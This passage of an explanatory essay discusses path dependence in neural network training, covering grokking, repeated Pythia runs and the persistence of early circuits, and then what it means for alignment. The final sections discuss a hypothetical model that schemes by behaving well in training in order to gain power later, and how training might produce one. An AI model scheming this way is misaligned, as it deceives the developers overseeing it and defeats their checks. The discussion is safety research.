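- Can someone predict the final model by inspecting it halfway through training?
- Do early circuits survive, or do later ones replace them?

Several mechanisms could make path dependence high. An early feature can remove the error that would have trained a competing feature, as computation A did to B in the earlier example. Some features need a chain of parts that are useless separately, like u and v, so whether they form may depend on what already exists. Other mechanisms would make path dependence low. Grokking can remove early circuits, the data may allow only one good solution, and many low-loss paths may connect solutions that look different. A run can also appear path-dependent for a long time, until a late circuit replaces whichever of the two alternatives the run had learned.

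One participant in the debate bet on almost no path dependence, because repeated training runs give such similar results. Another replied with an example of a network with 500 neurons per layer that learned to separate two classes of points. Penalising the absolute values of the weights for the first 100 steps or so changed the boundary between the classes, and the change lasted for at least 5,000 more steps. A simple intervention can therefore produce a result that random starts might almost never lead to. The two participants agreed about the facts but defined "path dependence" differently, the first as differences that arise by chance and the second as differences that someone could cause on purpose.

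A third suggestion was that path dependence is low for the loss but moderate to high for particular representations and behaviours. Much of the evidence fits this. The ten Pythia-410m runs all learned subject-verb agreement, but the leading head moved to different places in different runs. In *Same features, different encodings*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues trained networks on three tasks either through grokking or through steady improvement. Both routes led to the same features, but how efficiently the networks encoded them differed by up to a factor of ten. Behaviour can also vary, since some runs in the addition experiments succeeded and others failed. In those experiments and in the Pythia repetition task, larger models succeeded more reliably, so chance may matter less for any given skill as models grow.

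### Why path dependence matters for alignment

If early structure persists, developers can examine a model while it is still simple and expect what they find to hold later. For example, they could check whether it answers honestly and correct it with some confidence that the correction will last. If later training reorganises the model, developers may learn little about the final model from an early check, and their corrections may disappear.

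High path dependence has drawbacks too. Two laboratories that follow almost the same recipe could end up with models that behave differently in unfamiliar situations. The outcome would also be harder to predict from a general tendency of training, such as a tendency to produce simple circuits, because the order of learning would matter as well. Path dependence probably varies between training methods, in which case developers could choose a method partly for how path-dependent it is.

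Carlsmith considers the opposite possibility in a report on scheming, which means behaving well during training in order to gain power later. A network has so many weights that enough training might produce whichever kind of model it favours, whatever it builds first. Training might first produce a schemer and then turn it into a model that simply seeks reward, because scheming takes extra reasoning. Or it might turn a reward-seeker into a schemer, because a schemer can have simpler goals. In most of the discussion, however, Carlsmith assumes that what training builds first does matter.

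Having many dimensions makes it more likely that a path exists, but gradient descent also needs a slope along it. In grokking, weight decay can supply one, because the general circuit needs smaller weights. A preference for faster reasoning or simpler goals would have to affect the loss or the weight penalty just as gradually.

Carlsmith makes a related objection to one route to scheming. Suppose a model wants to collect gold coins during the current training episode, and training changes this into a desire for gold coins over all time. The new goal only drops the time limit, but gradient descent can't do that in one step. Each small change to the weights would have to increase the reward, and it isn't clear that making the goal slightly longer-term would do so. Carlsmith considers this a relatively strong objection but doesn't rule out a gradual route in a network with enough dimensions.
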